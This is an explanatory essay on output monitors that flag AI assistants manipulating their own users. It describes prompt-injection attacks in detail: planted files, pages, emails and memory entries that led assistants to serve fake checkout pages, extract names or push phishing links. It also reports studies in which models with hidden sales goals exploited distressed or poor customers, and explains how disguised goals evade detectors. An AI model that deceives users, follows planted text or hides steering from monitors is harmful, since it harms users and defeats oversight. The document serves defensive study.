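# Output monitors that detect an AI assistant persuading its own user

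## How an assistant comes to persuade its own user, and what an output monitor is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot answer questions, summarise pages and emails, and carry out tasks for their users. An assistant can also try to persuade its user to buy a product, reveal a password or make a decision that serves someone else's interest. An output monitor is a separate program that reads the assistant's replies and flags, labels or blocks the ones that seem manipulative. People disagree about how much such a monitor can catch, largely because a manipulative reply and a helpful one can look alike.

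Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes an attack that two of the security company's researchers, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, reported to Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2026. Acting as the attacker, they wrote plain-language instructions into a shared file or an email in the victim's mailbox. The rest of the file could be genuine. The user, unaware of this, asked the assistant to find the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant read the file or email and followed the attacker's instructions. It generated a page that looked like an Amazon checkout, with fields for an email address, a password, a delivery address and card details, and presented a link to it with a message like "Your answer is ready here." The link downloaded the page to the user's computer. When the user opened the page and filled in the form, it sent the entries to a server that the researchers controlled.

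In one variant of the attack, the user did not have to type any personal information. When the user asked for help with a finance report, the assistant gathered what it already knew about them, including when they usually visited a café and when they got home. It put this information in a file that transmitted its contents when opened.

Microsoft told the researchers that it had passed the findings to the product team. OpenAI replied through Bugcrowd, which handles its vulnerability reports, and classed the submission as "Not Applicable" on the grounds that Radware had not shown how the attack differed from any other in which someone persuades a victim to process or open a malicious file. When Radware later tried the attack again, it failed on both assistants, which suggests that the firms had blocked the specific methods the researchers used. Radware sells security products and does not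 report how many of its attempts failed. The case shows that the attack was possible on two major assistants, but not how often it would have worked on real people.

OpenAI's objection has some merit, since people have been opening malicious files for decades. Radware answered that here the victim starts the conversation, is waiting for a reply, and gets the link from a system they already trust. That difference matters for detection because companies train their staff to look for unknown senders, unexpected login requests, misspelled domains and artificial urgency, and a link that a user's own assistant gives in answer to their question may show none of these.

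### Planted text, from Bing Chat to poisoned memories

In Radware's case, an outsider gave the assistant its purpose. The purpose can also come from the operator (the business or person that deploys the assistant and writes its standing instructions) or from training, without anyone in particular intending it. Of the three, text planted by outsiders is the best documented publicly.

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page, file or email, and an assistant that reads it follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and explained why it works. A language model receives the user's request and the page it has fetched as the same kind of text, and it does not reliably distinguish text it should follow from text it should only read.

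Their best-known target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. With the user's permission, it could read the page open in the Edge browser through a sidebar. The researchers hid text in a page's code that told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name but did not say how. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. Once it had the name, it offered an exclusive link with an access code. The code was the name spelled backwards, so following the link could send the name to the attacker.

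In another test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won an Amazon gift card. The assistant added its own pressure, writing "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time." When instructed only to get a user to follow a link, it presented the link as an urgent security update for the browser. Greshake and colleagues thought a quieter version was arguably more dangerous, in which the malicious link simply appears among the suggestions for further reading. These were demonstrations without success rates, on a model that is now very old. They still worried people at the time, including Willison, who in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* called it "a huge recipe for trouble" to have chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources.

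*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes an attack that uses page summaries. An attacker adds a few lines to a web page, such as the description of a software project. A user reading that page in Firefox asks ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT returns a real summary followed, in the same tone and formatting, by a fake notice that a new device has joined the user's account, with a link to click. In a variant, the notice contains a QR code, which the user scans with a phone, so the desktop browser's usual protections do not check the link. Permiso repeated the test on its own web page to rule out a quirk of the software site, and stressed that Firefox was not at fault. OpenAI could not reproduce the first report. A fuller second report was marked "Not Applicable" and later a duplicate of an earlier one.

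The fake notice appears in the reply that follows the planted text, but in February 2026 Microsoft described attempts to plant text that would take effect weeks later. Many assistants now keep a memory, a list of facts and preferences that carries over from one conversation to the next. Some company websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to store the company in memory as a source to trust or recommend. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog, forgets about it, and later asks the same assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant's report strongly favours the company that planted the memory, and the finance chief signs a contract worth millions.

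Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for building the buttons are freely available, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot.

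Criminals also use planted text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October on a phishing campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The emails contained a lure for the human reader and invisible text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooks the email, the assistant's summary may present it as legitimate or urgent and send them back to it. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text would have the assistant add a "priority" task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

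### Hidden goals and learned tendencies

An operator can give an assistant a hidden goal directly, because it writes the assistant's instructions. A broker, for example, might instruct its assistant to favour the fund with the highest fee, and customers would be unable to see that instruction. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which an assistant with a hidden goal got the decision it was steering users toward 65.4% of the time.

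It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the tendency that comes from training. Developers commonly tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the model can learn to agree with users because agreement earns good ratings. Researchers call this sycophancy. Greshake and colleagues cite tests by Perez and colleagues in which models tuned this way read a short biography of someone with, for example, liberal politics, and then tended to answer with that person's views. A user who half believes something may well become more certain when an authoritative-sounding assistant confirms it, so agreement can persuade even if it doesn't look like persuasion. Training also seems to give models persuasive techniques that they use when someone else sets the goal. Bing Chat, for example, said that the gift card offer was about to run out, though nobody had told it to say so.

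Where a monitor should look depends on what is causing the persuasion. Planted text leaves evidence in a document, an email or a stored memory. An operator's goal is in the standing instructions, which the operator may not want to show anyone. A learned tendency has no written source and shows up only in how the assistant behaves, perhaps only over many conversations.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

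A monitor that flagged all persuasion would be useless, because a good assistant routinely persuades people, for example by giving a user reasons to back up their files or see a doctor about a symptom. Wachowiak and colleagues adopt a definition of AI persuasion as "a way of exerting influence to shape a belief or action", and divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on sound argument, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts and exploits biases. This division is workable, but philosophers who have tried to draw the line more exactly have not agreed on where it goes.

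The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Most definitions of manipulation belong to one of three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the person's reason, typically because the influence is hidden. This fits framing effects and gaslighting but has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which are not hidden. The second treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. This account also has trouble with nagging, since a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone need not deceive anyone. The third treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force, which includes nagging but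 leaves out trickery.

One solution is to join the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness of the target. For thinking about monitors, it is enough to define manipulation similarly, as influence that is hidden from the person or that exploits a weakness in their judgement instead of giving them reasons. This definition still leaves some cases unclear. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, holds that manipulation has no clear boundary, only cases that resemble the central examples more or less closely.

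Even a precise definition of manipulation would be hard to apply to a single reply, because much of what makes influence manipulative lies outside the words. The notice about a new device on the user's account is manipulation when it comes from a stranger's web page, but the same sentence is a useful warning when it comes from the company that runs the account and a new device really has appeared. Philosophers disagree over whether manipulation means offering reasons that are in fact bad or reasons that the manipulator believes to be bad. To apply the first definition, a monitor needs the facts about the user's account. To apply the second, it needs to know what the author of the notice believed. The reply may contain neither.

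Omission causes a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can manipulate people with accurate information by choosing what to include. An assistant with a poisoned memory might recommend a cloud provider in a report where every sentence is true, but leave out a cheaper rival. A reader would have to know the market to notice the omission. Some manipulation also can't be found in any single reply. Bing Chat's questions about the user's plans and work were small talk individually, but the sequence was an attempt to extract a name.

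Many definitions of manipulation require a manipulator who intends something, which also makes them hard to apply to learned tendencies. Michael Klenk's account may fit better. He defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for them to think or act that way. Whether a language model can care or fail to care is a separate question, but a model that agrees because agreement earned good ratings at least behaves in the way Klenk describes.

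### Where an output monitor sits

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor reads each of the assistant's replies before the user sees it. A monitor can also run alongside the conversation and comment on replies the user has already received. Both arrangements differ from input filters, which search documents and emails for planted instructions before the assistant reads them, and from monitors that inspect the private reasoning some models produce before they answer.

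The program is usually a language model itself. A developer can use an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose model instructed to classify replies as manipulative or not, or a fine-tuned detector, which is a model trained on labelled examples of manipulative and harmless text.

How much a monitor can detect depends on what it can read. If it had checked only the reply to Radware's user, it would have seen a short, polite sentence and a link. The whole conversation would have added the user's request for cheap headphones, which the reply appears to answer. The case would have been fairly easy if the monitor could also read the shared file or email, which contained the attacker's instructions in plain language. ChatGPhish would be similarly easy to detect from the source page, which shows that the account notice came from whoever edited the page, not from OpenAI. To detect a planted memory,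 the monitor also needs material from before the current conversation, since the instruction may have been planted weeks earlier.

A monitor that reads more widely must process far more text for each reply, and it needs access to the user's files and mail, which some users and employers will not want to grant to a second program.

After judging a reply, the monitor can log it for later review, add a label or warning, or block it. Logging doesn't help the user in the moment, but it may expose a pattern. A label or warning leaves the decision to the user. Blocking protects a user who would have ignored a warning, but it also deprives the user of the answer whenever the monitor is wrong.

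The "warden" that Wachowiak and colleagues built is a monitor that warns the user. It is an off-the-shelf model that reads the whole conversation but not the assistant's private reasoning. After each of the assistant's messages, it either stays silent or privately warns the user that the assistant may be steering them and suggests how to respond. It cannot block anything, and it never communicates with the assistant. They chose this design to preserve the user's autonomy. None of these actions changes what the assistant is able to do. Limits on links and downloadable files, which Radware recommends, are a separate defence.

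It also matters who runs the monitor. When an outsider plants text, the operator is a victim too and has good reason to install a monitor. An operator with a hidden goal has no such reason, and it could configure a monitor it controls to ignore that goal. Protection against operators would therefore have to come from the company that makes the underlying model, the user's employer, or the user.

### Four measures

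Four easily confused numbers describe how well a monitor works. Suppose an assistant produces 100 replies, 20 of them manipulative, and a monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless replies | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all replies that are manipulative, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. It does not depend on the monitor. Recall is the share of manipulative replies that the monitor flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Each of those eight flags is a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are manipulative, here 15 out of 23, or about 65%.

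A user who sees a warning cares mostly about precision, because it is the chance that this particular warning is right. A developer cannot get precision directly from a laboratory test, because it also depends on the base rate. Manipulation is presumably much rarer than one in five among the replies of a widely used assistant, and precision falls as the base rate falls, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. A developer can make the monitor flag replies more readily, but that tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate.

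All four figures also assume that somebody has already sorted the 100 replies correctly. A fake checkout page is easy to sort, but two careful people might disagree about a truthful recommendation that leaves out the cheaper product. The monitor's score would then depend on which of them did the labelling. Wachowiak and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their main measure by giving the assistant a hidden goal and counting how often the user's final decision matched it. This measures the user's decisions, but it does not show which of the assistant's messages a monitor should have flagged.

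## The view that the wording of a reply gives manipulation away

The main argument for monitors that judge a reply by its wording is that an assistant in a chat window influences its user almost entirely through what it writes. If it talks someone into a bad purchase, the sentences it used are on the screen, and a second program can read them.

Users are often badly placed to judge whether an assistant is manipulating them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which an assistant promoted sponsored products while concealing that it was doing so. People chose a sponsored product 40.7% of the time, about twice as often as when the products only had better placement. Fewer than one in ten could tell which products the assistant had promoted. Good experiences with an assistant can also make people less careful. In *Resistance Against Manipulative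 AI*, Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) had people play a quiz with hints from a language model, some of which argued for a wrong answer. Players followed a third of the misleading hints, and those who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at resisting. Earlier good answers don't affect the scores of a monitor that reads each reply separately.

Such a monitor also needs no cooperation from the business whose assistant it checks. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, list some parties that might run one: a platform that hosts many companies' assistants, a browser extension on the customer's side, and a consumer-protection body reading the transcripts that come with complaints. They assume each can see the conversation but not the operator's instructions.

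Researchers can also look for deception inside the assistant's model with probes, small classifiers that work on the numbers a model computes as it writes. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), probes in one study separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly, but they also partly reacted to conversations that were only about deception. The deception in that study was already visible in the models' transcripts or written reasoning. In AuditBench, a test on 56 models with built-in hidden behaviours, tools that worked from the outside did better than tools that examined the model's internals, though the outside tools could question the model and an output monitor can only read its replies. However, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect deception a model never puts into words. Few outside auditors could use a probe on a commercial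 assistant, because the company that owns the model usually keeps its internals private.

### Asking a language model to judge

The developer of an LLM judge writes an instruction that defines what to look for, and the monitor inserts the assistant's reply into it, often with the user's message. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) prints one such instruction for detecting commercial manipulation. It lists five forms, including casual product mentions that are really advertisements and unattractive options that make another product look good. The judge must first justify its conclusion with examples from the text and then answer YES or NO. The fifth form is recommending a single product instead of balanced options, so a judge that applied the definition literally would also flag an honest answer to someone who asked for the best product.

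If the judge answers only yes or no, the developer has no threshold to adjust. To get a score, the developer can use the probability that the judge assigns to the word "Yes", or ask it for a likelihood from 0 to 100. The monitor then flags every reply that scores above a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 50, a reply that scores 60 triggers a warning. Raising the threshold to 80 removes that warning, along with any correct warnings about replies that scored between 50 and 80.

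Developers also need to check that the judge applies the definition as a person would. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify real conversations. To check their ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales from "none" to "severe". The researchers then counted how often these 350 ratings matched the models' exactly and how often they were at most one step apart.

Wilczyński and colleagues proposed an early LLM judge called Manipulation Fuse. They tested it on 140 quiz hints from five language models, 20 of them truthful and 120 written in response to prompts for a wrong answer. Three annotators applied written criteria and found that 72 of the 120 were false or misleading. In many of the others, the model had given the right answer or revealed that the hint was false. When the judge saw both the hint and the prompt behind it, GPT-4 caught all of the misleading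 hints and Mixtral, an open model, caught 93%, but roughly a third of their flags were wrong.

The high recall is less impressive because the models also saw the prompts, most of which openly asked for a false or manipulative hint. Recall was substantially lower for every model when it saw only the hint, as an auditor would without access to the operator's instructions. The false alarms are easier to excuse. GPT-4 and Mixtral each misjudged truthful hints only twice in 40 readings, so most of their false alarms must have been on failed attempts to mislead. Wilczyński and colleagues also acknowledge that even human annotators found it extremely hard to say whether some hints were misleading.

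Some evidence suggests that manipulative writing has a distinct style. In one comparison, misleading hints were more emotional and less analytical than truthful ones, and used a more varied vocabulary. However, most of the misleading hints still relied on logical argument, and the comparison included only 20 truthful hints.

A judge's instructions can matter as much as the model it runs on. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) built a judge called SHIELD for chatbots that people use for company and emotional support. SHIELD looks for five problems, including guilt tactics that prolong a conversation and encouragement to withdraw from other people. It either lets a reply pass or writes a warning. The researchers sent 100 prompts to five chatbots, and a member of the team who had worked as a psychotherapist labelled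 the resulting conversations. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 labelled inappropriate, a recall of 59%, and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 labelled acceptable, or 5%.

Those figures came from an instruction that defined each problem. When the instruction only named the problems, recall fell to 30%. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, flagged nothing when the researchers used it in place of SHIELD. The test has two obvious weaknesses. Each conversation was a single exchange, although unhealthy attachment usually develops over weeks. Only one person did the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second clinician would have disagreed.

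An always-on judge can also be expensive. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a possible "rhetoric layer" that would highlight misleading sentences in everything a person reads. It would pick out the claims in a text, fetch the works it cites, run classifiers for different rhetorical tricks, estimate how serious each problem is and decide which ones to show. With five calls to a language model per sentence and 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, an hour's reading would use 3 million tokens. Forethought estimated that this would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Judging each assistant reply once would cost far less, but the total would still be a noticeable expense for a company with millions of users.

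### Training a detector on examples

A fine-tuned detector takes much less computing power to run. It starts as a small language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. The developer then trains it on many replies, each labelled manipulative or harmless. The detector gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and whenever a manipulative reply scores too low or a harmless one too high, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After several passes through the examples, the developer tests the detector on replies that were not used in training and sets a threshold, as with a judge.

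The harmless examples need as much care as the manipulative ones. If all the manipulative replies were about insurance and all the harmless ones about gardening, the detector could score perfectly by learning to recognise insurance. To avoid this problem, *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) inserted advertisements into chatbot answers and trained detectors on pairs of neighbouring sentences. Each pair with an advertisement had a counterpart containing the original version of the altered sentence. Both were on the same topic, so the detector had to learn what the advertisement had added.

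In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether advertisement detectors still work when the style of the advertisements changes. They generated new advertisements that were either overt or covert and appealed to either reason or emotion. Detectors trained to mark the exact location of an advertisement remained largely accurate, but simpler methods that would run easily on a user's own device did not. This is encouraging, but advertisements usually name a product, which a detector can look for, and guilt-tripping has no such marker.

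In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) compared how well judges and fine-tuned detectors identify manipulation. They had three language models write both sides of conversations between an assistant and a user. In one scenario, an assistant at airport security had to make a family feel guilty for not buying a faster screening. Some instructions named one of seven tactics, such as guilt-tripping or gaslighting, while others asked the assistant only to persuade or only to help. Seven people rated 553 of the conversations and found manipulation in 84% of those where the instructions named a tactic, 75% of those where they asked only for persuasion, and 10% of those where they asked only for help. A business that asks its assistant only to persuade could therefore get manipulation as well.

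Contro and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 conversations and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.61 on whether the assistant was manipulative at all. A different statistic, better suited to a collection that is mostly manipulative, gave 0.80. Agreement on particular tactics was lower, with an alpha of only 0.17 for "negging", which means making people feel bad about themselves so that they will comply. Two raters in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reached 0.91 or higher for every app when they judged how companion chatbots responded to a user saying goodbye. People seem to agree much more about a chatbot that pressures them not to leave than about a subtle put-down in a sales conversation, and a detector trained on their labels will reproduce that disagreement.

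Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, identified manipulative conversations with 96% recall and 87% precision. The best fine-tuned detector reached 83% recall and 79% precision. Both precision figures are inflated because most of the conversations were manipulative. When the two systems also had to identify individual tactics, their average precision was around 60%. Contro and colleagues concluded that neither was reliable enough for real use, because a monitor reading many ordinary conversations would raise too many false alarms.

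### An assistant with a sales target

The assistants in ChatbotManip mostly used a tactic because someone had ordered them to. A real business would be more likely to set a sales target and leave the method to the assistant. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a much larger study of that situation. In their opening example, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant to help choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. With no sales target, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. After the operator told it to promote the voucher, it began a sentence with "Considering how tight things are right now" and recommended the voucher.

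The example makes the manipulation easy to see because we know what the same model would have said otherwise. Jiang and colleagues based their method on this comparison. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, in 12 areas including health, housing and travel. They first asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, with no goal in its instructions. They kept a decision only if the model gave a clear answer at least 12 times and chose the same option in at least 80% of those answers. The other option then became the operator's goal. If the model started recommending it, the operator's instruction was the likely cause, because the model had consistently chosen the opposite without it.

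In each customer message, one sentence disclosed a fact about the customer. In the vulnerable version, the customer was very anxious, short of money, unfamiliar with the subject or without anyone to talk to. A matched version replaced that sentence with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The operator either gave the assistant no goal, stated the goal openly, told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, called the goal approved company policy, or offered the assistant points for success.

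Jiang and colleagues ran this on 15 models, nine open-source and six from OpenAI and Google. 7,745 combinations of model and decision passed the first check. The models gave 80 replies for each combination (four disclosures, two versions, five kinds of instruction and two replies per case), or 619,600 in total.

They then labelled whether each reply "pushes" and whether it "exploits". A reply pushes if it steers the customer toward the operator's option. It exploits if at least one sentence uses what the customer disclosed as a reason to take that option, to decide now or to stop asking others. Sympathising with an anxious customer doesn't count as exploiting, and neither does making an argument based on price. Replies to comfortable customers can also exploit, if the assistant uses their comfort as a reason to buy.

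Every model except GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option when instructed to. With an openly stated goal, the open-source models did so in 54.1% of replies, up from 13.9% with no goal, and the Gemini models did so in at least 86.5%. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the option in about 2% of replies or fewer, whatever its instructions.

To test whether the models targeted weakness, Jiang and colleagues measured how much more an operator's goal raised exploitation among customers with a given weakness than among those without it. In the open-source models, this targeting effect was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. There was no effect for people with nobody to talk to, and customers who knew little about the subject were exploited less than knowledgeable ones. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries against customers in this way. In one case, the operator wanted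 a customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to an emergency room, and Gemini 3.6 Flash told the anxious customer that because they felt so overwhelmed, the best thing was to rest in a dark room. In another case, GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite of what its operator wanted and advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for seat selection.

### What the detectors caught

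A detector in this study never saw the operator's instructions or the model's original recommendation. It had to find exploitative pushes among all replies, distinguish them from ordinary sales talk based on the merits of the options, and tell whether a push came from an operator's goal, since models sometimes push an option on their own.

Jiang and colleagues trained the detectors only on replies from open-source models with an openly stated goal, because an auditor could produce such examples independently. They tested the detectors on decisions that were not in the training data. Every test set contained equal numbers of positive and negative replies, balanced across models, decisions and customer messages, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that read only the customer's message scored exactly 50%.

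Separating exploitation from sales talk was the hardest task. The best fine-tuned detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message. A simpler program that looked only at which words and word pairs appeared was right about 64% of the time. The LLM judges did worse. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 62%, and three small open models scored 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

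The LLM judges did worse than the fine-tuned detectors, but the comparison was uneven. Two larger language models produced the labels; they were given the operator's goal and examined each reply sentence by sentence. The detectors were trained on thousands of these labels, while the judges were given only a short question. The study also did not test the largest current models as judges. It does show that training on a specific definition helps a great deal if there are enough examples. With only 824 training replies, the detectors' performance fell close to guessing, which may be why Contro and colleagues, with 553 conversations, found so little advantage in training.

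Two people checked the labels on 300 replies. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which has the same scale as alpha), was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed but only 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. When they agreed with each other, their labels nearly always matched the language models' labels too. However, the detectors were trained and tested only on replies that the two labelling models had labelled the same way. The 79% therefore describes performance on relatively clear cases, and a real monitor would also have to score the disputed ones.

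Jiang and colleagues tested whether the detectors had just memorised stock phrases such as "given your" and "since you" by having another model paraphrase the replies with the most telling phrases banned. They measured the result with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen exploitative push higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and the measure does not depend on the detector's threshold. AUROC fell by only 3.2 percentage points, so the detectors had learned more than the phrases.

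Exploitation, as the study defines it, depends on how a reply uses what the person has said. In another test, the researchers kept a reply the same and replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, so that the reply could be exploitative after one message and not after the other. On the cases where the label changed, a detector that read only the reply was right 50% of the time, as it had to be, because the reply was identical in both versions. A detector that read both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time.

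The detectors made more mistakes with vulnerable customers, who most needed protection. On replies from open-source models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes to these customers, depending on what the customer had disclosed, compared with 8% to 16% for the matched customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a comforting sentence and an exploitative one share most of their words when the customer is upset or poor. They recommend a lower threshold or human review for these replies.

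Every reply in the separation task pushed the operator's option, so the task did not test the detectors on honest advice. "Since money is tight, take the refund" also uses the customer's situation as a reason, and it is good advice. The task of finding exploitative pushes among all replies does include replies like that. The detectors did well on balanced sets in that task, with an AUROC of 94% to 97%. On a more natural mixture, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, the best detector caught 67% of them, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

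### Unfamiliar models, customers and disguises

A deployed monitor will be used on models and sales instructions that its developers never saw, so Jiang and colleagues tested the detectors under changed conditions. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained only on open-source models with an openly stated goal.

| Replies in the test | Separating exploitation from sales talk | Tracing a push to an operator's goal |
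|---|---|---|
| Open-source models, goal stated openly | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| OpenAI and Google models, goal stated openly | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Open-source models, goal hidden behind neutral advice | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI and Google models, goal hidden behind neutral advice | 90.1% | 53.3% |
| Open-source models, goal hidden behind a caring friend's tone | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Open-source models, goal hidden behind plain facts | 90.6% | 48.0% |

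The detectors recognised exploitation about as well when the replies came from models that were not used in their training, and when the assistant was told to hide its goal. This is the strongest evidence for the view that wording gives manipulation away. An auditor without access to a commercial model could train a detector on free models and catch much of the commercial model's exploitation. Leaving one of the 12 subject areas out of training also made almost no difference to detection.

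Detectors had more difficulty with new kinds of customers. A detector trained on three of the four disclosures and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 73%, compared with 84% for one trained on the same amount of data covering all four. The models used different tactics for different disclosures, which may explain the drop. They mostly offered anxious customers relief, told customers who were short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment, and offered to be someone isolated customers could rely on. Real customers also mention bereavements, illnesses and visa deadlines, and a detector can't be trained on every such disclosure. Even when the disclosure was familiar, unfamiliar wording lowered the score by about 6 points.

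How well the detectors could trace a push to its source depended heavily on how the assistant hid its goal. They could do this fairly easily when the assistant posed as a caring friend, but were close to guessing when it posed as a neutral adviser or gave only plain facts. The two human annotators also struggled with pushes from neutral-sounding assistants, reaching 56% and 66% accuracy on a sample of 50. On 50 openly instructed pushes, they reached 64% and 80%, while a detector reading only the reply reached 88%. So a program can outperform people when the goal shows in the writing, but it loses that advantage when the assistant hides the goal well.

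More varied training recovered much of the loss. Jiang and colleagues trained new detectors on a mixture of all four kinds of sales instruction, without increasing the total number of examples. AUROC on neutral-sounding replies from the OpenAI and Google models rose from 53% to 84%, and it fell by less than 2 points on the other replies. The mixture had to include hidden goals, because without them AUROC on neutral-sounding replies from open-source models stayed around 60%. However, a detector trained on openly stated goals and two of the disguises, the caring friend and the plain facts, reached 82% on the neutral adviser, which it had never seen. A developer therefore doesn't need to anticipate an operator's exact disguise, though doing so helps.

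Protecting a user in the moment depends more on catching the exploitation than on tracing it to a commercial goal. Tracing matters more to a regulator deciding whether to blame the business. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that a regulator could look them up instead of inferring them from the text.

The replies in the study were simpler than much real advice. Each came from a single exchange in English about an invented choice between two options, and the operator always wanted the option the model had originally rejected. The study also counted a reply as exploitation only if at least one sentence used the customer's disclosure as leverage, so every exploitative reply was certain to contain wording that a detector could flag. If the airline's assistant had praised the voucher's convenience and never mentioned that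 the refund was worth $270 more, the study would have classed its reply as ordinary sales talk.

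## The view that manipulation often leaves no mark in the wording

The airline's assistant could have persuaded the user to accept its voucher in true, calm sentences that left out the larger refund. People who doubt that monitors can judge replies by their wording expect a competent manipulator to write like this. In their view, a reply can steer the user through what it includes, omits and puts first. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the assistant's goal and on facts about the world, and the monitor may have access to neither.

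An assistant can learn to mislead users without any operator asking it to. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that tuning models on people's ratings can make them indifferent to the truth and lead to habits such as paltering, or misleading someone with true statements.

A monitor can't treat every omission as a warning sign, because any useful answer leaves out most of what could be said. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs a language model to label deception but to exclude "benign omission", such as shortening an answer or dropping irrelevant details. The exclusion is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which details were relevant.

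### Two identical recommendations

Suppose two people ask two shopping assistants for a cabin suitcase under $150. Both get the same reply: "I'd go for the Harrow 40. It weighs 2.4 kilograms, fits most airlines' cabin limits and has a five-year warranty." These details about the suitcase are true. The first assistant compared the suitcases in its catalogue and judged the Harrow the best. The second assistant's operator earns a commission on every Harrow sold and told the assistant to recommend it without mentioning that.

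Suppose an assistant gives two people the same reply recommending Harrow, but one recommendation is sincere and the other is bought. A monitor that reads only the reply must give both the same score, so it will either raise a false alarm about the sincere recommendation or miss the bought one. Reading the users' messages wouldn't help, since both people asked the same question, and neither would a different threshold or better training. Over many such pairs, recall equals the false-positive rate, AUROC is 50%, and precision equals the base rate. If one in 50 Harrow recommendations is bought, 49 of every 50 warnings about them will be wrong.

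Someone who knew the catalogue might find the recommendation odd if a lighter, equally sturdy suitcase were listed for $90. But the Harrow might be the best choice, in which case the second user has lost only an honest account of why it was recommended. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "process harm", the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, from "outcome harm", which occurs if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. A paid recommendation of the best suitcase may involve process harm without outcome harm.

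I have made the two replies identical by stipulation, of course, and real ones may differ.

 

In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the rest. Listing them first made little difference. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time when the assistant only listed those books first, compared with 22.4% in an ordinary search and the 20% expected by chance. They chose one 61.2% of the time when the assistant had instructions to persuade but not to hide it.

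The assistants rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but two subtler techniques, adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly, best predicted people's choices. This is only an association, since the assistants chose their own techniques, but it suggests that much of the steering came from how they presented the other books.

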